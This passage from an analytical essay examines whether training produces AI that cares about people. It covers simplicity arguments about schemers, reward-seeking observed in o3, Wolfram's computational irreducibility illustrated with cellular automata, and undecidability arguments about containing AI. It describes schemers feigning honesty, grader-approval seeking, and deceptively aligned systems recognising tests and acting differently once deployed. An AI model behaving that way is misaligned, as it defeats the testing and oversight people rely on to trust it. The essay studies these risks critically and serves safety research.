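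### Goals that point to what the model already knows

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that description length should be measured given everything that is already available, whereas so far the caring goal has had to be described from scratch. Sending the text of *Hamlet* to a stranger may require sending the whole play, but someone who has memorised it needs only the title. A language model has been trained on an enormous amount of text about what makes people's lives go well or badly, so it may need a much shorter description of the caring goal.

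Carlsmith uses this to question how much simplicity a schemer gains. He first estimates how many parameters a model needs to represent a concept such as honesty. If a model with a trillion parameters devotes at most 1 per cent of them to 10,000 such concepts, each takes up about a million, or a millionth of the model. But a schemer would save less than that, because it also has to understand honesty to pass for honest. The only relevant parameters are those needed to turn an existing concept into a goal. If the model has 2<sup>50</sup> concepts, about a thousand trillion, a 50-bit label is enough to pick out any one of them. At one parameter per bit, pointing to an average concept takes at most about 50 more parameters than pointing to the one that needs the fewest, which is one part in 20 billion of the model.

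If training favours simple goals only because they free parameters for other uses, an advantage of 50 parameters is negligible. Under the simplicity prior in the table, however, an advantage of 50 bits would multiply the odds by about a thousand trillion. If all the labels were equally long, caring about people would be as likely as any other single goal, but far less likely than the vast number of other goals combined. So the existing concept removes a particular disadvantage of the caring goal but doesn't make that goal the most likely one.

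The usual reply is that knowing what people value is different from valuing it. A fraudster who preys on lonely people may understand what they want better than their friends do. All of Hubinger's candidates, including the schemer, fully understand what their developers want, since scoring well requires it. So we can't tell which of them a model is from evidence that it understands human welfare very well. Yudkowsky and Soares accept, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that pointing an AI at what people want is easier than listing every human value with the right weight. But they doubt that current methods can do even the easier task, partly because the AI has to be pointed at the right notion of what people want.

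Understanding could still make concern more likely if the concepts used most in training tend to become goals. Carlsmith observes that if training produced whichever long-term goal was easiest to describe, the result might be a system with the goal of maximising hydrogen, even if every training task had been about gold coins. He is sceptical of this, and in most stories about schemers, their goals are connected with their training. But if being prominent in training makes a concept easier to adopt as a goal, it should also make the developers' intended goal easier to adopt. Concepts such as helping, harm and what the user wants come up constantly in post-training, far more often than hydrogen does.

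The rise in reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured in o3 suggests that this also favors the goal of winning the grader's approval. That goal leaves people out, but it isn't picked at random from a huge collection of goals. For present methods, the comparison that matters may therefore be among a handful of goals closely tied to training, only some of which include people.

Which of these goals a system learns may depend on how it behaves when reinforcement learning starts, since behaviours that are already common spread faster. In the simplified model in *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, the strategies a system tries first can determine the solution it ends up with. If a language model already tends to help because it cares about the user, reinforcement learning could strengthen that motive before reward-seeking becomes common.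 If it starts out thinking about its grader, the same process could work against concern for people, even though both motives fit the training equally well.

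## What computational irreducibility is

If the goal a system learns depends on fine details of its training, people may have no way to find out what that goal is except to train the system and look. Wolfram has argued since the 1980s that the only way to find out the outcome of many processes, including some with very simple rules, is to run them. His standard examples are far simpler than a neural network.

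### Two simple rules

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each black (1) or white (0), with a rule for producing the next row. A cell's new colour depends only on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule gives a new colour for each, so there are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 possible rules. The eight new colours, read as a binary number, give the rule its name. For Rule 30, they are 00011110, which is 30 in binary.

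Under Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its neighbours is black:

new cell = left neighbour + right neighbour, modulo 2,

where "modulo 2" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 2. In Pascal's triangle, each number is also the sum of the two above it. So if we start from a single black cell, the cell x places to the right of the centre after t steps is

C(t, k) modulo 2, with k = (t + x)/2,

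where C(t, k) is the binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose k things from t. If t + x is odd, the cell is white.

We don't even have to calculate the coefficient, because C(t, k) is odd exactly when every power of 2 in the binary form of k also appears in that of t. Take the cell 49,600 places to the right of the centre after a million steps. Here k = 524,800, and

1,000,000 = 524,288 + 262,144 + 131,072 + 65,536 + 16,384 + 512 + 64,

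524,800 = 524,288 + 512.

Both parts of the second number appear in the first, so the cell is black. Two places further right, k is 524,801, which also has 1 as a part. The first number doesn't have that part, so the cell is white. Finding either colour by simulation would require computing about a trillion cells.

Rule 30 looks hardly more complicated. If a cell or its right-hand neighbour is black, the cell takes the opposite colour to its left-hand neighbour. Otherwise it copies its left-hand neighbour. From a single black cell, the first rows are

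1

111

11001

1101111

110010001

The middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and looks random. Under Rule 90, the same column is 0 in every row after the first.

In 2019 Wolfram offered $10,000 for the answer to each of three questions about Rule 30's centre column. According to Silicon UK, the questions are whether the column ever becomes periodic, whether black and white cells occur equally often on average, and whether finding the nth cell takes at least on the order of n steps of work. *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (Wolfram, 2019) reports that the column does not become periodic in the first billion steps, but this doesn't show that it never will.

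All three questions still seem to be open in December 2026. In the most relevant recent result, *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) proves that the column never settles on one colour. It could still settle into a repeating pattern of two or more cells. *Rule 30*, a page from the amateur project Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler, listed all three as open in October, and no solution has appeared since.

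The third question is the closest to irreducibility, but even a "yes" would allow a method that took only n steps, whereas simulating n rows means working out about n² cells. A "yes" would exclude only shortcuts as large as Rule 90's.

### Why Wolfram expects no shortcut

The term "computational irreducibility" goes back to Wolfram's 1985 paper *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*. Much of physics consists of finding shortcuts, such as a formula that gives a planet's position a thousand years from now without tracing its path. Wolfram argued that a shortcut is possible only if the predictor's computations are more sophisticated than the system's own. But some systems are universal computers, which can carry out any computation given the right starting state, and he expected that no physical device could compute anything they couldn't. A predictor would then have no advantage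 over such a system, and the only general way to find out what the system will do would be to follow it step by step.

This argument applies to the whole range of programs a universal computer can run, not to each program individually. A laptop is a universal computer apart from its limited memory, but if it runs a program that counts to a million, we can easily predict the last number it will print. In *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) make the argument more carefully. If someone could greatly speed up a universal machine, every program it runs would speed up too. But computer scientists have proved that some problems do not allow such a speedup. So no method can greatly speed up every program, though a particular program may still have a shortcut.

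The distinction explains why sources seem to disagree about Rule 110, which Matthew Cook proved universal. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, call it the only elementary rule proved irreducible, while Zwirn and Delahaye list it only as a candidate. Israeli and Goldenfeld consider what the rule can do from any starting row, but Zwirn and Delahaye consider only the pattern that grows from a single black cell.

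Nobody has even shown that Rule 30 is universal. Wolfram Science's *The Wolfram 2,3 Turing Machine Research Prize* calls this an unsolved problem. But *Explorations in the Cellular Microworld*, an account of Wolfram's early work, points out that a system can be irreducible without being universal.

### A formal definition

A common definition, that a process is irreducible if the only way to reach its nth state is to go through all the earlier ones, is too strict if taken literally. A program could compute a slightly altered version of every row of a cellular automaton and correct only the last one. It would never produce the automaton's own earlier rows, but it wouldn't be a shortcut either.

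Zwirn and Delahaye's definition allows for such cases. Let E<sub>n</sub> be the state after n steps, and let T(n) be the time that the fastest step-by-step simulation takes to reach it. A program follows approximately the same path as the simulation if, on its way to E<sub>n</sub>, it writes down a series of intermediate results from which one fixed procedure can recover E<sub>1</sub>, E<sub>2</sub> and so on in order. The time F(n) that a recovery takes must be negligible compared with the average time for one step of the simulation:

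F(n) ÷ (T(n)/n) → 0 as n grows.

A process is computationally irreducible if every program that can compute E<sub>n</sub> for all n follows approximately the same path.

Zwirn and Delahaye prove that no program can then find the nth state substantially faster than the fastest simulation that computes all the states before it. Their proof alters any program that finds E<sub>n</sub> so that it recovers each earlier state along the way, which adds a negligible amount of time compared with T(n). The altered program is a step-by-step simulation, so it can't be faster than the fastest one. The original program therefore can't be substantially faster either.

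Speedups by a constant factor don't count, so a computer that is ten times as fast doesn't make a process reducible. The program must also work for every n, because a program for a single n could print a stored answer.

By this standard Rule 90 is reducible, since simulating n rows takes time proportional to n², but a program can write out the nth row directly in time proportional to n. For Rule 30, nobody knows a substantially faster method than simulation, but nobody has proved that there isn't one. Zwirn and Delahaye leave open the problem of finding an explicit process that provably meets their definition.

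At least one of the several candidates suggested for computational irreducibility fails, namely the function 2<sup>n</sup>, written in decimal digits. Doubling repeatedly and writing out every result takes time proportional to n², because the numbers get longer. But squaring 2 ten times gives 2<sup>1024</sup>, and with fast multiplication, repeated squaring takes much less time than n². This shortcut is not apparent from a list of the powers of 2, so we should be cautious about calling a process irreducible just because we see no shortcut.

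### The Principle of Computational Equivalence

Wolfram thinks complicated processes are normally irreducible. His Principle of Computational Equivalence, from the 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*, holds that almost all processes whose behaviour is not obviously simple are equally sophisticated as computations. If so, a scientist's brain or computer is no more sophisticated than a turbulent river or Rule 30, and generally can't work out what they will do faster than they do it. *Wolfram's Computational Equivalence*, a 2002 magazine article, notes that the principle is very broad, because even extremely simple automata can behave in ways that are not obviously simple.

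The principle is an unproven conjecture about which systems are irreducible. When Alex Smith proved that a tiny abstract computer with two states and three symbols is universal, Wolfram Science presented the proof as "new evidence" for the principle. The proof is evidence that very simple systems can be universal, but a single case doesn't show how common this is.

Much of the other evidence is visual. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram compares two automata that produce simple repeating patterns with a third that "appears to be computationally irreducible". But appearances can mislead, because Rule 90 also produces a disorderly-looking pattern when it starts from a random row, and the shortcut still works. Any cell after a million steps depends on just 128 cells of the starting row, and it is black if an odd number of them are black.

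A predictor that is no more sophisticated than the system it studies might still find a faster way to the answer, so equal sophistication does not guarantee irreducibility. Two computers that can run all the same programs may take very different times to solve the same problem if one uses a better method.

In 1985 Wolfram acknowledged a weakness in the case for irreducibility in nature. Physicists knew how to build universal computers out of electric circuits, colliding spheres and chemical reactions, but he called these constructions "arcane" and conceded that irreducible problems would be rare if they occurred only in such constructions. He thought they were common because scientists study many systems only by simulation and know few shortcuts. Wolfram doesn't seem to say whether the shortcuts don't exist or people just don't know them. Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten favour the second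 reading in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011). On that reading, irreducibility partly reflects the present state of mathematics, and a discovery could remove it.

### Chaos, undecidability and randomness

Several other ideas also explain why something is hard to predict, and writers sometimes run them together with irreducibility.

A chaotic process magnifies small differences in its starting conditions. For example, take a number x between 0 and 1 and keep replacing it with 4x(1 − x). The gap between two nearby starting values roughly doubles at each step, so an error of one part in a billion ruins the prediction after about 30 steps. But this process has a shortcut. If the first value is sin²(θ), the value after n steps is

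sin²(2<sup>n</sup>θ).

Someone who knew the starting value exactly could calculate the nth value directly, so a more precise measurement would help. It wouldn't help with Rule 30, because we already know the starting row exactly and still have no shortcut.

A yes-or-no question about all programs, or all starting patterns, is undecidable if no single procedure can answer it correctly in every case. An example is whether a starting pattern will ever die out in Conway's Game of Life, a universal automaton on a two-dimensional grid. Running a pattern for a million steps shows whether it dies out by then, but if it is still alive, it might die out later, and there is no general way to work out how long to wait. By contrast, anyone can find the colour of any given cell of Rule 30 by running the rule for long enough. Wolfram treated undecidability as a possible result of irreducibility when a question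 concerns an unlimited future. A question about a fixed number of steps is always decidable, though irreducibility can mean that answering it takes a lot of computation.

Randomness is also distinct from irreducibility. Suppose we toss a fair coin to choose the colour of each cell in the starting row. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) proves that the centre cell of every later row is then equally likely to be black or white, under any rule where changing the left-hand neighbour always changes the result. This applies to Rule 30, but also to Rule 90, which has a shortcut.

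A string of symbols is incompressible if no program much shorter than the string can produce it. A record of a billion coin tosses is almost certainly incompressible, because fewer than one in a million such records can be shortened by more than 20 bits. But a program that contains the record can print it without a long calculation. The first billion cells of Rule 30's centre column, by contrast, are extremely compressible because a few lines of code can generate them, but every known way to run that code takes an enormous number of steps.

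### Pockets of reducibility

Even an irreducible process can have features that are easy to predict, which Wolfram calls pockets of reducibility. Rule 30 has some along its edges. The black cell at the right-hand edge of the pattern moves one place to the right at each step. Because this cell is always black, the cell just inside it alternates between black and white from one step to the next. It is white after any even number of steps, so we know without running the rule that it will be white after a million steps.

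The regularity extends inward from the edge. *Computing functions through the orbits of dynamical systems* (2026) proves that each diagonal line of cells parallel to this edge repeats with a fixed period. But the periods grow, and according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler, the 54th diagonal repeats only after 4,194,304 rows. The centre column crosses a new diagonal at every step, so the order at the edge has not helped anyone predict the column.

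### Predicting the large scale

Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for another kind of predictability. They condensed an automaton's row by dividing it into blocks of N cells and replacing each block with a single symbol, which discarded some of the detail. They then checked whether the symbols followed a rule of their own. For every possible starting row, running the original automaton for N steps and then condensing the row had to give exactly the same result as condensing the row first and running the new rule for one step.

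Rule 146, for example, produces a seemingly random pattern. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells into blocks of three and called a block black only if all three cells were black. The blocks follow Rule 128, under which a cell is black at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are black now. Rule 128 is trivial to predict, because black regions just shrink from both ends. Solid black runs shrink the same way under Rule 146. A run of 99 black cells loses one cell at each end per step, whatever surrounds it, so a single cell is left after 49 steps.

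Israeli and Goldenfeld condensed 240 of the 256 elementary rules in ways like this, including Rule 110, which they count as irreducible. They failed with the other 16, which are Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and colour reversals. They concluded that irreducibility is a poor measure of a physical system's complexity, since physicists seldom need every detail.

Israeli and Goldenfeld admit that the result for Rule 110 is trivial. The rule never produces the sequence 01010, so that sequence can appear only in the starting row. If we call a block of five cells black when it contains that sequence and white otherwise, every block after the starting row is white. This prediction is correct but gives almost no information about what the automaton is doing. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) leaves out this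 qualification when it reports that Rule 110 becomes a much simpler, predictable system.

Their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, gives a better example, a universal automaton with 14 colours designed by Albert and Culik. Its rule leaves some cases open, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled these in so that a cell keeps its colour. They could then condense the automaton to one with four colours in which nothing ever changes. The condensed version shows three kinds of lasting structure in the original and leaves out the complicated activity around them. So a system that can carry out any computation may still have large-scale features that are easy to predict and worth knowing.

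Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that they failed with Rule 30 and the others only because they lacked the computing power to try larger blocks. Part of their reason is that, in most automata, some sequence eventually turns out to be impossible, as 01010 is in Rule 110. This can't happen with Rule 30, because every sequence has a possible predecessor. We can choose any two cells at the right-hand end of the previous row, then use the rule to work out the rest from right to left. Rule 30 may still have a simple large-scale description, but it would have to be of a less trivial kind.

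Critics of Wolfram think he gave up on predictive laws too easily. *Prediction* (2010) argues that physics works because physicists look for approximate answers. A cubic metre of office air contains more than 10<sup>25</sup> molecules, and each one's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but physicists can still predict the air's pressure and temperature. This is a strong reply to anyone who infers from irreducibility that nothing useful about a system can be predicted, but it doesn't guarantee that the feature someone cares about will be predictable. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that an automaton often allows several large-scale descriptions. An observer can choose among them, but the automaton's rule determines which are available.

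## Whether irreducibility rules out guarantees about an AI's conduct

Wolfram doubts that anyone could guarantee an AI's good behaviour in advance. In his 2023 essay on AI and the future of work, Wolfram asks whether people could prove a theorem that an AI will never do anything "crazy", and answers that they couldn't on any realistic definition of the word. Set out in steps, his argument is:

1. An AI that uses the full power of computation will carry out irreducible computations.
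2. Nobody can foresee everything an irreducible computation will do, so it can always surprise us.
3. Therefore no rule, training or test can ensure that such an AI never does anything bad.

He applies this even to a carefully drafted constitution for AIs, because the people drafting it could not work out all its consequences. We also could not predict from a good test record what an AI would do in a kind of earthquake nobody had seen before.

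The conclusion doesn't follow from the first two steps alone. An irreducible process can surprise us in some ways and be reliable in others, because it has pockets of reducibility, and an AI's good conduct might fall within one. Wolfram accepts that such pockets always exist, so the argument depends on how often they include the properties people care about.

### Programs that almost add one

In his July 2026 essay *Towards a Theory of Bugs*, Wolfram looks for errors in some of the smallest possible programs. A Turing machine has a tape of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a few internal states. At each step, the digit under the head and the machine's current state determine which digit the head writes, whether it moves one cell left or right, and which state the machine is in next. Wolfram writes a number on the tape in binary, runs the machine until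 the head moves further right than it started, and reads off the result.

One machine with three states seems to add one to its input. It does so for 0 through 6, but it turns 7 into 9. Normally its head sweeps left, carrying digits where necessary, and then returns without changing anything. When the input ends in three 1s in binary, as 7 (111) does, the head writes wrong digits on the way back. It therefore also fails at 15, 23 and every other number that is one less than a multiple of 8.

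With four states, the first error can come much later. One machine correctly adds one to every input up to 62, then turns 63 into 72. More than nine million of the roughly four billion four-state machines add one correctly to every input, and someone who tried only the first 60 inputs couldn't tell this machine from those.

These errors are less arbitrary than they look. In binary, 7 and 63 consist entirely of 1s, so a tester who understood carrying would try them early. Random testing would also expose the three-state machine quickly. It fails on one input in eight, so the probability that 35 inputs drawn at random from a large range all miss the error is

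(7/8)<sup>35</sup> ≈ 0.009,

or less than 1 per cent. But other errors are much rarer, and Wolfram reports that in his work on simple programs he has sometimes had to examine trillions of cases before something unexpected turned up.

Wolfram proves, rather than just tests, that seventeen of the smallest machines, those with two states, add one correctly to every possible input. To add one to a binary number that ends in a 0 followed by m 1s, a machine must replace those digits with a 1 followed by m 0s. Wolfram treats the machine's rules as axioms and shows that it does this when m = 0. He then shows that if it does this for some m, it also does it for m + 1. It follows that the machine works for every m.

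A proof is sometimes possible even when the details look disorderly. Wolfram also examines cellular automata that are supposed to turn a block of n coloured cells into a block of 2n. One of them produces a complicated pattern that takes about 9n steps to settle, with irregular fluctuations. But the pattern's border can only stay still or move inwards, and it could stop moving for good only if everything inside it died out, which the rule makes impossible. The automaton therefore always doubles its input. For another automaton that looks much the same, Wolfram found no errors up to n = 100,000 but has no proof that there are none.

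He nevertheless thinks that a complete proof of correctness is "essentially incompatible" with a program's doing any significant computation. He argues that if we could foresee everything a program would do, we wouldn't need to run it. But we can know that a program's answers will be right without knowing what they will be. Suppose a program searches for the prime factors of a large number and, before printing them, checks that they are prime and that their product is the original number. We can prove that it will never print a wrong answer, although nobody knows a quick way to predict the right one. This works because factors are easy to check, but it is much harder to check whether an action is good for people.

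### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Several writers have tried to strengthen the case against guarantees with theorems about undecidable questions. The oldest concerns the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can do this correctly for every program and input.

If such a program, H, existed, we could write another program, D, that takes the code of any program P and uses H to find out whether P would stop if given its own code as input. D then loops forever if the answer is yes and stops if it is no. When D is given its own code, it runs forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run forever. H is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

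*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares H to a librarian whose catalogue lists whether each book will have a sequel. One writer decides to look up her own book and do the opposite of what the catalogue lists.

Rice's theorem extends the result to almost any question about what programs do, and is the basis for Yudkowsky's remark about multiplication. If some programs have a certain kind of behaviour and others don't, no single procedure can sort all programs correctly into the two groups. The theorem doesn't apply to questions about a program's text, such as how many lines it has.

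Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this reasoning to harm. Suppose that a procedure called Harm could tell whether any program R, given any input D, would harm people. Take any program T with input I, and build a new program that does two things in order:

1. run T on I, in isolation from the outside world;
2. carry out an action that harms people.

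The new program reaches the harmful action only if T stops, so we could find out whether T stops by running Harm on the new program. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so Harm can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend their argument from arbitrary programs to a superintelligence by assuming that such a system could simulate any program, and that its input, the state of the world, could be complicated enough to include any program's input. Predicting whether the system would do harm would then be as hard as predicting it for all programs.

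Alfonseca and colleagues also set a very high standard for containment, requiring a control strategy to block the system whenever it would do harm and allow it to act at all other times. They conclude that in practice people would have to accept an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". The theorem rules out a checker that never approves a harmful program and never blocks a harmless one, but the errors could all be false alarms. A cautious checker could approve only programs for which it had found a proof of safety within an hour, and block everything else. It would block many harmless programs, perhaps including every useful one, but would never approve a harmful one.

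### All programs and a chosen program

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, makes the same point about AI as the one about chips that multiply reliably. Engineers don't need to judge arbitrary programs. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but we can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable, and researchers have proved that much larger programs, including an operating system, meet their specifications.

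The assumption about simulating any program doesn't fully answer this objection. Turing pointed out that a person with paper, pencil and rubber, following strict instructions, is also a universal machine, able to carry out any program by hand. But people choose what to work on for reasons, and most never simulate an arbitrary Turing machine. CSER argues that developers could likewise design an AI that did not run arbitrary programs. This may be harder than it sounds, since coding agents already write and run programs. Still, an agent that runs a program to sort a list is very different from one that will follow any unknown program it is given.

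*Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, a forum post that takes the theorems seriously as a warning, accepts that they don't prevent anyone from building a reliable calculator. It argues that they shift the burden of proof. Anyone who wants to guarantee that an AI is safe would have to show that it will not use arbitrary programs as it works, and it is an open question whether a system restricted in this way could still be generally intelligent. This is a reasonable demand of anyone who offers a guarantee, but few developers of language models offer one.

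### Whether a smarter system must be unpredictable

The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, gives a proof that doesn't use Turing machines. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

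Yampolskiy's proof overlooks the possibility of predicting a system without matching its ability. Someone with a second copy of a chess engine, running on the same settings, may be able to predict the first copy's every move without being any good at chess. Yampolskiy could reply that he meant a person working unaided, but then the proof shows only that the person can't predict every decision. A beginner who can't predict a grandmaster's moves can still be sure that she won't move a rook diagonally. Similarly, the prediction that an AI will never poison its users rules out one kind of action and leaves open which of the others it will choose. We might lack good grounds for that prediction, but this doesn't follow from the definition of superintelligence.

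Yampolskiy concedes that people may predict a superintelligence's behaviour better than chance, and that chess programmers knew their machine would try to win even though they didn't know what moves it would make. He also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld's finding that irreducible automata can be predictable on a large scale. He still concludes that AI can be made safer but never 100 per cent safe.

In a later paper, *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020), he argues that this isn't good enough, because there is no such thing as partial safety when humanity's existence is at stake. But an AI with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction is far safer than one with an even chance, though neither is 100 per cent safe. The paper also quotes Yudkowsky's warning against declaring friendly AI impossible in theory, because such a claim covers every possible mind, including those of humans,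 "some of whom are nice and wish they were nicer".

### Competing systems as a remedy

Hector Zenil's work with Soler-Toscano and Joosten treated irreducibility partly as a limit of present mathematics, but he now draws a much stronger conclusion about AI. *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, argues that full alignment is mathematically impossible. The paper holds that any generally intelligent system must be computationally universal. By Gödel's theorem, a formal system expressive enough to describe universal computation contains true statements that it can't prove. When an AI meets such statements, it will have to rely on rough rules or outside data, and may behave unpredictably. Adding a second system to control the first doesn't help, because the second has the same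 limitation.

The argument from Gödel's theorem has the same gap as Alfonseca and colleagues'. A system may be unable to prove some statement about whole numbers and still never hurt people. To show that alignment is impossible, the argument would have to connect the unprovable statements to harmful actions, and Gödel's theorem doesn't do that.

Their remedy is to stop trying for perfect alignment and encourage many AIs with different goals, so that no single one dominates. They claim that the probability of all the agents becoming harmful at once falls exponentially as their number grows. If there are n independent agents and each becomes harmful with probability p, that probability is

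p<sup>n</sup>.

With ten agents and p = 0.1, it is one in ten billion. But the probability that at least one becomes harmful is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>,

which is about 65 per cent for the same ten agents. More agents therefore make people safer only if the well-behaved ones can stop the others and are willing to. Yampolskiy believes that several AIs are harder to make safe than one. Independence is doubtful too, since companies train their models on much the same text by similar methods. And if irreducibility prevents any guarantee about one AI, it must also prevent a guarantee that a whole population of them will keep each other in check.

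The researchers tested the idea by having language models debate ethical questions, such as how to stop the exploitation of natural resources even if this required radical changes to civilisation. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, the version published in 2026, reports ten debates in each of two set-ups, with 1,029 comments in all. In the first, a human expert in AI ethics tried to provoke commercial models, which the 2025 version lists as ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, LLaMA and Grok. In the second, open models debated each other, and two of them were instructed to provoke the rest with contrarian or extreme arguments.

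To detect changes of opinion, the researchers scored each comment for stability:

0.4 × similarity in meaning to the recent discussion + 0.3 × stability of complexity + 0.3 × stability of emotional tone.

They counted a sharp drop in this score as a change of opinion. The commercial models rarely changed their opinions and kept to a narrow range of ideas. The open models changed theirs often, mostly under the influence of the two provocateurs, and their comments covered a wider range, with more than 12 clusters of meaning. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that this variety makes a population of AIs more resilient.

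The debates don't show that. No model in them tried to gain power, so the others had no chance to stop it, and a model that a provocateur can easily persuade might be a poor safeguard. The commercial models also faced a human provocateur while the open ones faced other models, so the difference in their behaviour may have come partly from who was provoking them. The result is some evidence that commercial safety training makes models' stated opinions harder to change, which a developer could just as well see as an advantage.

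### Building only systems with provable properties

Melo and colleagues accept the undecidability results and propose restricting what people build, so that no one has to determine whether an arbitrary AI has some desired property. Developers would start from a small set of components that they had proved to have the property, and combine them only in ways that preserve it. They could build infinitely many different systems this way, all with the property.

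The argument begins with whether a computation stops. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations, such as additions and multiplications, so a single pass through it always ends. If its input is L bits long, there are only 2<sup>L</sup> possible inputs, so in principle one could check them all. In practice there are too many. A 40-character message, at 8 bits per character, has 2<sup>320</sup> possibilities, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

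Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter. Suppose we have a judge, a program that takes an input and the AI's output and returns either "acceptable" or "unacceptable". The system runs the judge on every output before releasing it, and replaces anything unacceptable with a harmless standard reply. This guarantees that every output the system releases is acceptable by the judge's standard, however irreducible the network's workings are.

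Agents are a harder case because they run a network repeatedly and might never stop. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), proposes a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. The system should have few enough final states, perhaps 32, for specialists to study each one carefully. The judge would also have to consider the outputs' combined effect, since someone can plan a fraud in a series of emails that each look innocent.

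The guarantee is only as reliable as the judge. A judge could easily check that a prescription doesn't exceed the maximum dose, but nobody knows how to write one that determines whether advice will be good for the patient in the long run. Melo and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and describe forced stopping as a starting point that makes it possible to check alignment but doesn't produce it.

A perfect filter would also leave the AI's goals unchanged, so it would guarantee good conduct but not concern for people. The proposal also doesn't describe what happens by default, since developers currently prove no such guarantees about their models. Wolfram doubts that anyone can be sure of what a trained network will do, and he compares it to a trained wild animal.

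### Confidence without proof

People rely on many things they can't prove safe. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that nobody can prove that opening a smartphone app won't set off a chain of events that launches nuclear missiles, yet billions of people open apps every day. The researchers aren't sure that such confidence without proof would be justified for a superintelligence.

Human conduct can't be guaranteed either. Wolfram admits that nobody can prove the people in charge won't do something crazy, and that history has plenty of examples where they did. He suggests we find it reassuring that they will suffer the consequences along with everyone else. In a news report on the containment paper, Yuan (2021) quotes Alfonseca making much the same point about machines as intelligent as people: "Is it possible to control a human being in all circumstances?"

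The comparison shows that a demand for proof is too strict, but it doesn't show that we should trust AI as much as we trust people. We have a lot of experience with people, their minds are like ours, and most of them have little power. With an AI more capable than any person, we would have less evidence and more to lose from a mistake.

Testing can supply some of the missing evidence, but only if the tests are representative. Random inputs soon expose the machine that turns 7 into 9 because its errors don't depend on whether it is being tested. Wolfram notes that a sufficiently sophisticated program might in effect recognise the test inputs and treat them differently. An arithmetic machine would do this only by a strange coincidence, but a deceptively aligned AI would do it on purpose. A million successful tests would then be weak evidence of how the AI would behave once it had real power.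 Developers would need other evidence, for instance from the model's internal workings, or from experiments like the one on o3 that changed what the model believed about its grader.

### What a missing guarantee says about goals

Suppose Wolfram is right that no one can prove that a powerful AI will always act well. To see what this implies about its goals, let C be the hypothesis that the AI cares about people, and N the fact that nobody can prove it will act well. By Bayes' theorem, the odds in favour of C after learning N are

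the odds before × P(N, if C is true) / P(N, if C is false).

According to Wolfram's argument, no proof about conduct is possible for any system that uses the full power of computation, whether it is caring or indifferent. The lack of a proof has probability 1 in both cases, so it doesn't change the odds that the system is indifferent. Similarly, the theorems about all programs rule out a general method for identifying either AIs that will never harm people or those that will.

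Failing to find a proof can be evidence that a claim is false when true claims of that kind usually have proofs we can find. If someone tried and failed to prove that a two-state machine adds one to its input, we should suspect that the machine makes mistakes, because the proof is short for machines that don't. Nobody has a method that would find a proof that a large neural network cares about people, even if it does, so the lack of a proof is almost no evidence that it doesn't.

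Irreducibility may still be a good reason for caution. *Taming the Fire of Intelligence* argues that an AI whose values we don't know is dangerous whatever those values turn out to be, and that perhaps no one should build it. This is advice about how to act under uncertainty, not a claim that such an AI would certainly be destructive. One commenter observed that calling it inherently unsafe, rather than just unpredictable, requires the further assumption that safe systems are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. That assumption is close to premise 3, which irreducibility doesn't support.

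Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues expect AI to have no drive of its own to help or harm people, because it lacks the evolutionary and cultural history that gave humans their motives. That argument is about where goals come from, and it doesn't depend on whether AI is predictable.

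## Whether irreducibility makes indifference more likely

We can infer almost nothing about what a powerful AI wants from the fact that nobody can prove it will act well. But irreducibility could also affect the AI's goals through training. Wolfram thinks that training works by finding computations that happen to score well, which nobody designed and nobody can read. If he is right, one might expect the resulting system not to care about anything the score didn't measure.

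### A pattern that lives for fifty steps

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram looked for the simplest systems that can learn. One of them, the rule array, is a variation on a cellular automaton in which each position in each row has its own rule, either Rule 4 or Rule 146, instead of all cells sharing one rule. Under Rule 4, a cell is black in the next row only if it is black now and both its neighbours are white, so a single black cell stays in place forever. Under Rule 146, a cell is black in the next row if it and both its neighbours are black now, or if one neighbour is the only black cell of the three. The arrangement of the two rules has the same role as the weights in a neural network.

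The task is to find an arrangement in which the pattern that grows from a single black cell survives for exactly 50 steps and then dies out. Training goes like this:

1. Run the array from a single black cell and count the steps until every cell is white.
2. Pick one position at random and switch its rule.
3. Run the array again. If the lifetime is now further from 50, undo the switch. Otherwise keep it.
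4. Repeat until the lifetime is 50.

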